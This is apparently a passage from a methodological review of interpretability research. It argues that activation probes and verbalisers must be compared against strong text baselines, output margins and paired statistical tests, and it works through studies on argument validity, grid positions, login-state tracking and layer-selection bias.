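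In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama3-70B and a model of similar size, Qwen2.5-72B, to predict from an MMLU question alone whether Llama would answer it correctly. Llama's predictions about itself were 77.6% accurate and Qwen's were 78.2% accurate. They conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness. But Llama answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so always guessing "correct" would be about as accurate. The similar accuracies may mean only that neither model learned much about which questions Llama gets wrong.

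When the predictors could also read Llama's answers, Qwen did better than Llama. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge, since it answers 83.5% of the questions correctly itself. Llama might still have private information that helps less than knowing the right answer. Their most accurate predictor, a Qwen3-8B trained on the successes and failures of eight models, judged Llama-3.1-8B's answers with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.807 for Llama's own untrained confidence in its answers. This is a good reason to use such a predictor to catch errors, whatever Llama's activations contain.

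The evidence from behaviour other than correctness is mixed. In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct each learned to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's answer. Each was as accurate at predicting the other as the other was at predicting itself. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), by contrast, found that a model's explanation of its own answer helped others predict its behaviour more than an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, even when the different model was stronger. In this second study, the predictor is given an explanation to read. A model that explains its own answer can include information about how it reached that answer, which any reader can then use.

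### Turning activations into sentences

Some newer tools replace the probe with a second language model, the verbaliser, which receives activations and describes them in words. The verbaliser can answer open questions, but a correct answer may come from the target model's processing, from the input text preserved in the activations, or from the verbaliser's own training.

Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, separated these possibilities for two methods. Patchscopes inserts the activation of one token into the verbaliser without training. Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT) inserts the activations of all tokens and fine-tunes the verbaliser to answer questions about them. A typical task is to name the currency of a country mentioned in the input. For the text baseline, they gave the same language model the input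 and the question as ordinary text, without activations.

| Model | LIT | Patchscopes | Text baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

The scores are average accuracies over six tasks, and neither method beat the text baseline. Li and colleagues then trained a separate model to reconstruct the input text from the activations at layer 15. Llama answered the currency questions from these reconstructions with 0.82 accuracy, compared with 0.78 for LIT on the same layer. On questions about athletes' sports, accuracy was 0.76 with the reconstructions and 0.83 with LIT. A verbaliser could therefore do well on many of these questions by recovering the text from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

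To test for knowledge that only the target had, they taught it facts about invented people with invented attributes. The target learned these facts, but both verbalisation methods scored zero on all six attributes. This could mean that the activations didn't contain the facts, or that the verbaliser couldn't express names it had never learned. The reverse experiment, in which only the verbaliser had learned about the people, is easier to interpret. The verbaliser named their attributes with an accuracy of 0.12 to 0.50, although the target's activations couldn't have contained them.

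Activation oracles are verbalisers trained on many such tasks. Most of their training consists of predicting words near an activation's position, so they become good at recovering nearby text. As a result, an oracle can seem to describe a model's reasoning when it is only paraphrasing the words the model has just processed, a problem that *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* calls text inversion. For example, if a model writes about modular arithmetic and then hesitates, an oracle that reports uncertainty about modular arithmetic may have recovered only the topic.

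The researchers tested oracles for Qwen3 models on three tasks where nearby text doesn't help, and the oracles performed at or near chance on all three. When asked to predict the answer to an arithmetic problem before the model wrote it, an oracle gave the same few numbers whatever the problem was. The oracles did show some signal on tasks closer to their training, such as detecting a slight change to the activations before it affected the model's text. The researchers recommend running every oracle without activations as a standard check of how much it can answer from its own knowledge. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) also names text inversion as an obstacle to evaluation. The paper's improved training made the oracles more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable.

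Text inversion doesn't explain every success. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests fine-tuned copies of a language model that each hint at a different secret word without saying it. Three copies processed the same formatting and user message, and a verbaliser trained only on the original model gave a different answer for each copy's activations. Someone who saw only that text could not have told the copies apart.

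## Tasks built so that the text gives nothing away

Copies of a model that have learned different things can produce different activations for the same text. A single model always produces the same activations for the same text, so the text has to change whenever the label does. Researchers can still choose examples in which simple classifiers can't use that change to predict the label, and then check that these classifiers fail.

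The basic tool is a matched pair, two examples with different labels that share every feature available to the text baseline. Sion (2026), in *Before the Choice*, states that a classifier given only those features can't exceed 50% accuracy over all pairs, because it must give both examples in a pair the same answer and can be right about at most one. Someone might always train a stronger version of an ordinary text baseline, but no amount of training can raise this limit. The limit doesn't apply to classifiers that can use other differences between the two texts.

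### How careless labels create a signal

Villuri and colleagues turned to matched examples after their probes for written conclusions had only tied with ten visible features of the answers. The labels in that test came from keyword overlap with a reference answer. The researchers then had the answers judged by two language models, which agreed in at least 99% of cases. With these better labels, the visible features performed much better than the probes.

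| Labels | Ten visible features | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword overlap | 0.870 | 0.856 |
| Judges, strict standard (4B model) | 0.947 | 0.818 |
| Judges, lenient standard (4B model) | 0.970 | 0.837 |

The scores are AUROCs on new data. Without the comparison to the ten features, a probe score of 0.818 would look like good evidence that the model represents its own mistakes.

The keyword labels were also unreliable. The keyword rule marked 15.7% of the answers as correct, but the judges accepted only 5.5% under their strict standard, so at least 65% of the "correct" labels were wrong by that standard. For example, if the right conclusion is "The module is marked as tested" and the rule requires the words "module", "marked" and "tested", then "The module is not marked as tested" passes, while a correct paraphrase without those words fails. A long answer that repeats all the premises is also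 likely to contain the keywords.

These labels partly reflect an answer's length and vocabulary. Activations preserve both, so a probe can predict the labels well without using any information about correctness. Testing on new data doesn't reveal the problem, because the same rule produces the new labels.

*The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found a similar effect in hallucination detection. Researchers in that field often label an answer a hallucination if its ROUGE score, a measure of word overlap with a reference answer, is below a cut-off. Answers of more than 100 tokens consistently fell below the usual cut-off, whether or not they were right. One detector, eRank, measures how many dimensions a model's internal representations effectively occupy. On Mistral-7B's answers to one set of questions, its AUROC was 0.925 with ROUGE labels and 0.678 with labels from a language-model judge. Its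 scores had a correlation of 0.80 with answer length, so much of its performance on the ROUGE labels probably came from length. With the judge's labels, the average length of Mistral's sampled answers had an AUROC of 0.713 across three datasets, slightly higher than eRank's 0.697.

### Valid and altered conclusions

Villuri and colleagues next had the models read some premises and a candidate conclusion, then answer with one word, YES or NO, whether the conclusion follows. The arguments come from a corpus introduced in *The Geometry of Reasoning* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The corpus contains the same logical structures written out in many topics. Villuri and colleagues used 30 structures in 20 topics each, for a total of 600 arguments.

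Each argument appears once with its valid conclusion and once with a foil, which is the same conclusion with a single edit that makes it invalid. In 527 of the 600 foils, the edit reverses a statement, for instance by adding "not". Others swap parts of the sentence. For example, the foil for the valid conclusion "the application builds successfully and CI marks the module as tested" exchanges "application" and "module". The premises are the same in both trials, so they can't predict the label alone.

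Qwen3-0.6B answered YES to all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50% and its answers contained no information that a probe could copy. Changing the order of the two options in the question made no difference.

The probe was a logistic regression on the activation at the answer token. Villuri and colleagues trained it on 29 logical structures, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for every structure, so the probe couldn't succeed by matching a test argument to a training argument with the same structure but a different topic. They chose the layer using only the training structures.

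The probe reached an AUROC of 0.964. A baseline that measured how many words the candidate shared with the premises scored 0.759, and one that used vectors from a general-purpose text encoder scored 0.642. The probe scored at most 0.60 in the first few layers and levelled off at about 0.95 by layer 16. By contrast, Wang and colleagues' probes for malicious prompts were already at least 94% accurate on the first layer. Probes can evidently read the phrasing of a malicious dataset much earlier in the model's processing than they can read validity.

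### The same test without the premises

The word-overlap score of 0.759 means the text did give a good deal away. A foil might also sound implausible by itself. To measure this, Villuri and colleagues removed the premises from the model's input and probed the activations again.

Without the premises, the probe's AUROC fell only from 0.962 to 0.817, and with premises from a different argument it was 0.828. The probe could therefore get about two thirds of its advantage over guessing from the candidate alone. Negated sentences were the easiest to spot, with an AUROC of 0.933 without premises, and most of the foils contain a reversed statement. The headline figure of 0.964 is therefore weak evidence that the model checks conclusions against premises.

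The evidence is much better for role swaps, which exchange who does what in a sentence while keeping its words, so a classifier that uses only single-word counts can't separate the two versions. Villuri and colleagues generated 46 role swaps with a fixed rule, as part of 503 additional foils that no language model had written. On the role swaps, the probe scored 0.915 with the premises and 0.592 without them. The sample is small, but a difference of 0.32 is far too large to be sampling error.

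This control has an advantage over an ordinary text baseline because the same network processes the shortened text. A weak text classifier may miss a cue in the candidate that the model detects, such as an odd combination of subject and verb. In this control, the model itself processed the candidate and mostly did not detect such cues.

A simple comparison between the candidate and the premises could still explain some of the result. If the premises mention that "the application builds", the valid conclusion repeats those adjacent words and the foil "the module builds" does not. A classifier that counts word pairs shared with the premises might identify many of the swaps without any logic, much as word pairs were enough in the restaurant example. Villuri and colleagues don't report a score for such a classifier. The role-swap result supports the claim that the activations relate the candidate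 to the premises, but it doesn't show whether that relation involves more than shared word pairs.

### Positions on a grid

Villuri and colleagues also built a spatial task, designed so that the candidate alone would not indicate whether it was true. An ant starts at the origin of a grid and follows instructions such as "move 3 units left" and "move 2 units up". The candidate states a final position for the ant. For these two moves, the true candidate is $(-3, 2)$, and a false one might be $(1, -1)$.

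The researchers made the false candidates by shuffling the true endpoints among paths with the same number of moves, so that no path kept its own. True and false candidates therefore contain the same positions equally often, and a probe given only the candidate scored 0.500, as intended.

| Paths | Candidate alone | Probe with the whole prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 4 to 6 moves | 0.500 | 0.581 |
| 2 or 3 moves | 0.500 | 0.704 |

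These scores are for Qwen3-0.6B, which again answered YES every time. Villuri and colleagues conclude that the model partly computes the position on short paths, and that there is almost nothing for a probe to find on long ones. The low score on long paths shows that their procedure doesn't produce high scores on every task. It can't prove that the model has no information about those positions, since a linear probe might fail to extract it.

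The score on short paths needs a further control, because the moves and the candidate together contain simple cues. If a path includes "left" but not "right", the ant must end at a negative horizontal position, so the foil $(1, -1)$ is wrong whatever the distances are. Applying this rule doesn't require adding up the moves. If each move goes in a random direction, only 12.5% of two-move paths contain both "left" and "right", compared with 66% of six-move paths, so a model that compared only directions and signs would also do better on short paths.

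Foils with the same signs as the true endpoint would remove this cue. Testing for the cue would also require a text classifier that can combine words from the moves with numbers in the candidate. A classifier that only adds up separate weights for each word and number would miss the cue, even though the rule is simple.

### The model's own scores for YES and NO

A model that always answers YES may still favour YES more strongly when the conclusion is valid. Before choosing a word, the model gives every possible token a score. The output margin is the score for YES minus the score for NO:

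$$m(x) = u \cdot h_L(x)$$

$h_L(x)$ is the activation that enters the output layer, and $u$ is the difference between that layer's weights for the two tokens. If the model has to choose one of them, it answers YES when the margin is above zero. So the margin is a linear classifier on the last activation, and its weights come from the model's training rather than from labelled examples. McKenzie and colleagues used nearly the same score for their prompted language models.

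A badly placed threshold can hide a good ranking here too. Qwen3-0.6B's average margin was 4.6 standard deviations above zero and every margin was positive, yet the margin's AUROC was 0.887. When Villuri and colleagues fitted one new threshold on the other logical structures, accuracy rose from 50% to 81%. Setting the threshold at the median worked equally well and required only knowing that half of the conclusions were valid. Adding four worked examples to the prompt moved the average margin almost to zero and raised accuracy to about 82%, while the ranking of the trials stayed similar.

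| Model | Accuracy of written answers | Output margin, AUROC | Probe, AUROC | Probe minus margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 50.0% | 0.887 | 0.964 | 0.076 |
| Qwen3-4B | 93.2% | 0.979 | 0.989 | 0.010 |
| Qwen3-8B | 84.8% | 0.980 | 0.989 | 0.008 |

The last column differs slightly from the other two because of rounding. The 8B model's written answers were less accurate than the 4B model's, mainly because 113 of the 8B model's answers contained neither YES nor NO.

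Researchers describe a model as having "hidden knowledge" when its activations reveal more than its outputs do. For Qwen3-0.6B, comparing the probe with the written answers would suggest a gap of 0.464 AUROC, but comparing it with the margin reduces the gap to 0.076. For the 8B model, the gap between the probe and the margin is 0.008. Anyone who can see the model's token scores can get nearly all of this information without a probe.

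Even these small gaps may partly come from training, because each probe learned from 1,160 labelled trials and could use any layer, whereas the margin used no labels. The gap for the 4B model still has some practical value. The probe was right on 63.4% of the 82 trials that the model answered wrongly. Its overall accuracy was 95.0%, so replacing the model's answers with the probe's would correct about 52 errors and introduce about 30 new ones.

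The margin is a baseline for claims about hidden knowledge and can't replace a text baseline. If the model treats negated sentences as implausible, both its margin and a probe can reflect that, and the small difference between them doesn't show whether the model used the premises. The margin also depends on the choice of answer words. When Villuri and colleagues told Qwen3-4B to answer "B" for a supported conclusion and "A" otherwise, its margin had an AUROC of 0.03 with one order of the options. The model still separated the conclusions almost perfectly, but with the letters reversed. A probe would have seemed far better than the margin there only because of the answer letters.

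### Hidden knowledge of facts

The gap can be much larger for factual questions. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) sampled 1,000 answers per question from each of three models, using about 1,700 questions. They measured how often each scoring method ranked a correct answer above an incorrect answer to the same question. The probe's result was on average 40% higher than that of the best method based on the model's outputs. The difference was 57% for Gemma-2-9B and 14% for Llama-3-8B.

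That best output score was the probability the model gave to "True" when asked whether an answer was correct, which is close to an output margin. A badly placed threshold can't explain the gap, because the measure depends only on ranking. One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus that shares its model number with a BMW engine. In this example, Gemma's probability for "True" ranked five of eight pairs correctly, while the probe ranked all eight correctly.

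Villuri and colleagues say that most of what earlier work calls hidden knowledge is already in the model's output scores. Their results support this for checking short arguments, where everything the model needs is in the prompt. Gekhman and colleagues' results suggest that it doesn't hold generally for recalled facts, but their comparison is limited because the probe was trained on labelled answers to other questions, while the output scores involved no such training. Comparing answers to the same question removes the effect of question difficulty, but the wording of the answers may still contain cues, and the study compares the probe with output scores rather than with a text classifier.

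*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) shows how much it can matter to compare answers to the same question. The study predicts whether an answer will be correct in models that run the same layers several times. Across questions, a baseline of output probabilities and six question features reached an AUROC of 0.681, and the activations alone reached 0.683. Adding the activations to the baseline raised its AUROC by about 0.05. But when the study paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question, the baseline ranked the correct one higher in only 52% of pairs, compared with 74% for the probe. Question features can't distinguish two answers to the same question, and the output probabilities evidently added very little. The test had only 73 pairs, so the 95% confidence interval for the probe runs from 64% to 83%.

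### A probe on another model family

Villuri and colleagues report that a probe trained on Qwen3-0.6B had an AUROC of 0.990 when applied to Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini, and they conclude that different models share the computation. Taken literally, the procedure is doubtful, because a linear probe only works on vectors of the length it was trained on. Lengths vary even within one family. Qwen's configuration files list 2,048 numbers per vector for Qwen3-1.7B and 4,096 for Qwen3-8B.

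Activation vectors of equal length wouldn't be enough to transfer a probe between two separately trained models, because the same coordinate has no common meaning in both. Lee and Kondor had to align the activations of two models before transferring a probe. Villuri and colleagues describe no such step, so they probably trained a new probe on Phi's activations for the same logical structures. If so, the 0.990 is a useful replication because it shows that validity is easy to read from a second model family, but it doesn't show that the two models represent validity in the same way.

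### A state the transcript never names

Another way to keep the label out of the text is to make it depend on a sequence of events. In an informal experiment published as a blog post in 2026, Qwen2.5-1.5B processed about 4,000 invented sessions with a login system. A user could always read files but had to log in before writing. Three failed logins locked the account permanently, and logging out reset the failure count. These rules define six states, such as "logged in", "two failures" and "locked". The transcript never named the current state, and the third failed login produced the same error message as the first two.

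A logistic regression on the activations predicted the state after each event. Some combinations of events lead to the same state in any order, but the state after a login and a logout, for example, depends on which came last. The cases where order matters were therefore scored separately.

| Method | All cases | Cases where order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Always guessing the most common state | 20% | not reported |
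| Classifier on the transcript | 76.9% | 53% |
| Best possible result from event counts | not reported | 60.4% |
| Probe | 88.6% | 80.8% |

The probe beats the text baseline by 12 percentage points overall and by 28 where order matters. No classifier that ignores order can exceed 60.4%, which is the same kind of bound as Sion's. The activations must therefore reflect the order of events.

The experimenter also trained probes on random labels tied to the phrasing of the transcripts. These control probes did well enough on early layers to show that the probes there were partly memorising templates. The main results therefore come from layer 18, although layer 4 had scored higher.

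Activations can reflect the order of events without the model keeping track of a state. For example, a rule that finds the most recent successful login or logout can tell whether a user is logged in, without following the session step by step. A text classifier that used the order of the last few events would have tested for this shortcut. Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that language models do not update world states incrementally from token to token, which makes this kind of shortcut more plausible. A model may also narrow down the state without determining it. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) therefore uses separate probes for the full state and for its parity, a two-valued property that rules out some states but doesn't identify the right one.

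The probe failed where the model would have had to count. Among the cases where order matters, it distinguished "two failures" from "locked" only 50.8% of the time, and no layer did meaningfully better. The experimenter concluded that the model doesn't store the count. But Nikolaou and colleagues proved that activations determine the text, so it is safer to conclude only that a linear classifier trained on these sessions couldn't recover the count.

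The probe's errors changed as the session went on. Immediately after a second failed login, it correctly labelled the state "two failures" in 82% of cases. After five to eight uneventful turns, it did so in only 10%, and usually predicted "locked" instead. The experimenter suggests that the model grows more certain that the account is locked, but the probe may simply have learned how often each state occurs after a long quiet period. A locked account stays locked, while a user with two failures may soon try again, so long quiet periods could be more common after a lockout. A baseline that used only the number of turns since the last failed login would show whether this explains the change.

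To find out whether the model had kept a wrong count, the experimenter trained two more probes on separate halves of the data. The two probes agreed on only 34% of the cases that the first probe had got wrong. If the activations had clearly encoded a wrong count, both probes should usually have found the same one. The disagreement suggests that the probes were guessing, although training on half the data also makes them noisier.

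### The price of control

Sion's own experiment shows how hard it can be to remove every shortcut to the label. It tested whether a language model's activations reveal the path the model would have followed after an option it did not choose. In the first test, the probe had a paired accuracy of 0.020 on 293 pairs, compared with 0.195 for a baseline that used the text and the observed choice. The second test had a new leak, because a probe that recognised the chosen option could identify the other one by elimination.

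For the third test, Sion built pairs of invented worlds with the same choice, the same remaining options and identical activation vectors for those options. Only the rules of the worlds differed, and this changed the correct answer. The probe's accuracy was 0.521, which is consistent with guessing ($p = 0.18$). Sion doesn't take this as proof that the model lacks the information, since it might be elsewhere in the activations or too weak to detect with 141 groups of worlds.

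Matched pairs also make the chance level harder to calculate. With two possible answers, a guesser can be expected to get both members of a pair right 25% of the time only if its two guesses are independent. A guesser that always gives the two members different answers gets both right in half of the pairs, and one that always repeats its answer never does. Sion first set the chance level at 0.25 but, before collecting the data for the third test, corrected this by scoring each world separately against 0.5.

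Careful matching usually leaves few examples. In Villuri and colleagues' expanded set of 1,703 trials, only 73 foils had the same words as the valid conclusion, apart from small grammatical changes in three of them. They tested models with at most 8 billion parameters and acknowledge that they didn't test natural tasks with less certain labels. The login experiment covers one small model and one set of rules.

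A more basic difficulty is that few concepts have labels that a program can calculate. Anyone can check where an ant ends up, but no rule determines whether a request is harmful or a reply is deceptive. Changing one word to reverse such a label also tends to change the topic, as it did when Wang and colleagues replaced bombs with bread. Results on artificial tasks also don't automatically carry over to other settings. A model that can't follow an ant for six moves may still represent ordinary situations well, and one that distinguishes swapped roles in short proofs may fail to do so in a long conversation.

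Choo and colleagues came closer to ordinary language with their misleading requests to assistants. Llama's probe beat word counts on all three labels, with its smallest lead, 12 points, on the label for outside information. But the requests still contained cues, some of which pointed the wrong way. The probe's advantage on them shows that it relies less on those cues than word counts do, but not how it would perform if there were none.

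## Running and reporting the comparison

Most researchers have to use ordinary prompts, whose wording partly predicts the label, because they can't build a task in which the text doesn't predict it at all. The probe's gain over the text baseline then depends on many small decisions about data and training. For instance, trying more layers for the probe than text classifiers for the baseline can produce a gain of two points even when neither the probe nor the text classifier has learned anything.

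### Settle the claim and the text first

A researcher should choose which of the four claims to test before training anything, because someone who sees the scores first may choose the claim that fits them. Each claim needs a different comparison. The majority baseline is enough for a claim about decodability. A claim about a concept needs a comparison with the strongest text classifier the researcher can train, and a claim about privileged information needs a comparison with other language models that read the same text. A claim about use requires changing the activations.

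Every comparison should include the majority baseline, because a text classifier can do worse than a constant guess. In Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, the strongest text classifier predicted correctness with 79.4% accuracy on questions from before Llama's cutoff, while always guessing "correct" was right 80.7% of the time. The probe beat the text classifier by 5.8 points but beat the constant guess by only 4.4 points.

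The easiest way to ensure that the probe and the baseline have access to the same text is to save, with each activation, the exact text the model had processed at that point, including hidden instructions and the model's own output, and give that text to the baseline. Baez and colleagues gave their text classifier only the last reply, so the probe had an advantage, and nobody can now tell how much of its gain came from the extra text. Many sentence encoders also ignore everything after a fixed number of tokens, so they may process less of a long conversation than the researcher thinks.

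### Give both classifiers the same labels and the same effort

The probe and the text baseline should share their training examples, labels, folds and measure of success. The surface-text control in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) uses the same data splits, kind of logistic regression and balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on the two classes) as the paper's probes. If researchers test the two classifiers on different prompts, one set may be easier than the other, and they can't compare the results prompt by prompt.

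A probe and a text baseline trained on the same data can still be tuned unequally. The penalty on large weights can change a classifier's score by several points, and the best penalty for 4,096 activations is rarely the best one for word counts. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026), a study of whether activations predict later events in a story, tried five penalties for every probe and chose among them on validation data. It also allowed its text predictors up to 10,000 fitting steps and its activation probes 5,000, so the text predictors are less likely to have lost because their fitting stopped early. Mendi and Bent instead fixed the penalties in advance, with a stronger one for the probes than for TF-IDF. Different penalties are reasonable for such different inputs, but without a search we can't tell which classifier got the more suitable one.

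Having few labels especially hurts classifiers based on word counts. Suppose a telltale word occurs in 1% of harmful prompts. With 50 harmful prompts in the training data, there is a 61% chance that none of them contains the word, in which case the classifier can't give it a weight. With 500, the chance is below 1%. A probe depends less on having the word in its training data, because the language model learned from its own training text which words are similar. *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) studies several kinds of probe with few labels and reaches the conclusion given in its title.

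A probe's gain over a text baseline, measured with 50 positive examples, may reflect only general information about words. To check this, a researcher can train both classifiers on increasing numbers of examples and report the gain at each size. If the gain is still shrinking at the largest size, more labels would probably shrink it further. A text baseline built on pretrained embeddings is also useful because the embeddings already encode some similarity between words.

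### Choose the layer without the test prompts

Qwen3-1.7B has 28 layers, which gives 29 sets of activations counting the embeddings. Kazei compared the best of these with the best of four text baselines, choosing both by their test scores. If every classifier guessed at random on 500 test prompts, half of them positive, each would score 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The best of 29 independent guessers would average about 54.5% and the best of four about 52.3%, so the probe would appear to beat the baseline by an average of 2.2 points through chance alone.

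Neighbouring layers have similar activations, so the 29 probes make many of the same errors and the real effect is smaller. Kazei measured this effect by shuffling the labels, which left nothing for either classifier to learn. The best layer's probe still beat TF-IDF by 0.6 points on average, and by at least 1.3 points in one shuffle out of twenty.

Repeating the analysis doesn't remove this bias. All 30 random subsamples of ConfabQA used the best of all the layers, so they share the same bias, which could make a small gain look reliable. Across these subsamples, Llama's gain for correctness on all questions averaged 0.9 points and ranged from 0.2 to 1.9. Kazei himself warns against treating a gain of about one point as evidence.

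The size of the bias varies. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) probed twelve layers in each model and found that the best test score exceeded the score of a properly selected layer by only 0.001 to 0.019, depending on the task. Preliminary runs for that study had searched more layers in deeper models, which gives those models more chances of a lucky score. In *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, the study of networks for brain recordings, choosing the layer on validation data lowered the best score by 0.034 on average and by up to 0.191. In 9 of 36 cases, a middle layer had appeared to beat the network's output but did worse when the layer was chosen on validation data. Small test sets increase the bias because each score is noisier.

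*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that selection did not inflate its scores for predicting correctness, but its comparison doesn't show how much picking the setting with the best test score would have added. Careful selection gave 0.905 for one model and 0.788 for another. The ordinary analysis gave 0.910 and 0.761, but it used a fixed setting of eight dimensions instead of choosing one by test score.

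Nested cross-validation avoids the bias by making every choice inside the training data:

1. Set one fold aside for testing.
2. Run a second cross-validation on the remaining folds. Use it to choose the probe's layer and penalty, and the text baseline's features and penalty.
3. Retrain the chosen probe and the chosen text baseline on all the remaining folds.
4. Score each of them once on the test fold, then repeat the steps with the next fold.

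The chosen layer can differ between folds. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) ran 50 such rounds on 444 programming tasks. The procedure chose layer 30 in 16 rounds, layer 29 in 13 and layer 33 in 8. The resulting score describes the whole procedure rather than any single layer. Neighbouring layers also scored about equally well, which is another reason not to build a theory on layer 30.

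Training a probe at every layer in every inner fold can take a long time. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a simpler classifier to choose the layer: the difference between the two classes' average activations, which needs no iterative fitting. Tsatsos also selected layers this way, and repeated the analysis with one fixed layer per model to check that the results didn't depend on layer selection. The chosen layer may not be the best one for logistic regression, but that can only make the probe look worse.

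### Keep related prompts in the same fold

A classifier can do well on near-copies of its training prompts just by recognising the template. ConfabQA's questions come from 21 template files with up to 100 questions each, and an automated audit flagged 63 groups of near-duplicates among the 400 unverified recent questions. Random folds split such groups between training and test data.

Template matching helps the probe and the text baseline by different amounts, and which one benefits more is hard to predict. TF-IDF matches questions that share words, while a probe may also match paraphrases. Holding out whole templates removes this advantage from both classifiers. Holding out whole sources is stricter, because prompts from one dataset often share a style even when their templates differ.

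Related examples should also be kept together in the inner folds, which are used to choose settings. *The Confidence Manifold* grouped related examples in its outer folds but not in its inner ones. Its final scores still come from unfamiliar groups, but ungrouped inner folds favour settings that exploit near-copies, so the procedure may choose one that does poorly on new groups. Tsatsos kept prompt groups intact in both the inner and outer folds.

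### Compare the classifiers prompt by prompt

Consider an invented test with 500 unrelated prompts. The probe is right on 450 of them and the text baseline on 430.

| | Text right | Text wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right | 405 | 45 |
| Probe wrong | 25 | 25 |

The probe's accuracy is 90% and the text baseline's is 86%, a gain of 4 points. Their separate 95% intervals are 87.4% to 92.6% for the probe and 83.0% to 89.0% for the text baseline. The overlap between these intervals is weak evidence that the difference could be chance, because both classifiers were scored on the same prompts and most of the uncertainty in the two scores comes from prompts that are easy or hard for both. Only the 70 prompts that exactly one classifier got right contribute to the difference.

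Let $b$ be the number that only the probe got right, $c$ the number that only the text baseline got right, and $n$ the number of prompts. The standard error of the gain is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

With $b = 45$, $c = 25$ and $n = 500$, this is 1.7 points, so the 95% interval for the gain runs from 0.7 to 7.3 points. McNemar's test asks how surprising the split between $b$ and $c$ would be if each disagreement were equally likely to favour either classifier. With a correction for the fact that counts are whole numbers, its statistic is

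$$\frac{(|b-c|-1)^2}{b+c} = \frac{19^2}{70} = 5.16$$

This corresponds to a $p$-value of about 0.02. The gain is probably real, although it could be less than one point.

The same totals can lead to other verdicts.

| Only the probe right | Only text right | 95% interval for the gain | $p$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 2.3 to 5.7 points | 0.00002 |
| 45 | 25 | 0.7 to 7.3 points | 0.02 |
| 70 | 50 | −0.3 to 8.3 points | 0.08 |

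In the top row, the probe is right on every prompt the text baseline gets right, and on 20 more. In the bottom row, the probe and the baseline never fail on the same prompt, and the 4-point gain could well be due to chance. A reader who sees only "90% against 86%" can't tell these cases apart, so a paper should also report the two disagreement counts.

When there are only a few disagreements, an exact version of the test computes the probability directly by treating each one as a fair coin flip. Mendi and Bent use it to compare a model's decisions before and after they alter its reasoning, and it can compare a probe with a text classifier in the same way.

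McNemar's test doesn't apply to AUROC, because AUROC isn't a count of right answers. The researcher can use a bootstrap instead, drawing a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, computing both AUROCs on it and recording the difference. After 1,000 draws, the middle 95% of the differences form the interval. Both classifiers must be scored on the same draw, or the advantage of pairing is lost. Tsatsos bootstraps the OR-Bench prompts in this way but compares the probe and the text classifier for Llama-3.1-8B by noting that their separate intervals overlap. An interval for the difference would have been a more sensitive test of that 0.03 gain.

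### Resample whole groups

These calculations treat the 500 prompts as unrelated. Suppose instead that they come from 50 templates with ten prompts each. If the probe handles a template better than the text baseline does, it will tend to do so on all ten prompts, so the test contains fewer independent comparisons than it seems to. For groups of $m$ prompts, the standard error grows by a factor of

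$$\sqrt{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation, between prompts in the same group, of the probe's advantage. With $m = 10$ and $\rho = 0.3$, the factor is 1.9. The interval for the 4-point gain then runs from −2.3 to 10.3, and the evidence for a gain is gone.

A researcher can avoid estimating $\rho$ by bootstrapping templates instead of prompts, drawing 50 templates with replacement and keeping all ten prompts from each. The interval then widens if the prompts in a template behave alike. The method becomes unreliable with very few templates, because a handful can't show how much templates vary.

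Tsatsos had only eight groups on XSTest and calculated intervals from the eight fold scores. He points out that these intervals are too narrow, because any two folds share six of their seven training groups and their scores are therefore correlated. We can't estimate how much too narrow they are from one dataset, and no formula solves this problem. He sensibly bases his conclusions on the agreement between four model families and on the separate OR-Bench prompts.

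Kazei's results show how much an unsuitable interval can mislead. For Llama's answers to obscure questions, the gain ranged from 2.7 to 23.7 points over 30 balanced subsamples. Every subsample contained the same 38 questions from the rarer class, and only the questions drawn from the more common class varied, so the range is a poor guide to how the gain would change with new questions. A bootstrap over individual questions gave an interval from −3.3 to 11.8 points. The bootstrap used a fixed layer and only the TF-IDF baseline, so the two results aren't fully comparable, but Kazei accepts that this gain is consistent with zero.

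### Leave room for a gain

A text baseline with 97% accuracy makes three errors on 100 test prompts. A perfect probe would correct all three, and the exact test would give $p = 0.25$. If the probe and the baseline disagree on fewer than six prompts, the $p$-value can't fall below 0.05. On 500 prompts, the baseline makes 15 errors. A perfect probe would clearly beat it, but a probe that corrected ten of those errors and added five of its own would be one percentage point more accurate, with a $p$-value of 0.30.

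Errors in the labels lower the ceiling further. Baez and colleagues had a person check 100 of GPT-5's sycophancy labels, and the person agreed with 88. On Gemma's factual conversations, both the probe and TF-IDF reproduced GPT-5's labels very well, so the 0.01 difference between their AUROCs could come from one of them copying GPT-5's mistakes better.

Symmetric error bars are also misleading when scores are near 1. Mendi and Bent report an AUROC of 0.976 ± 0.045 after the model's reasoning, a range that extends to 1.021 even though AUROC cannot exceed 1. Bootstrap percentile intervals stay between 0 and 1.

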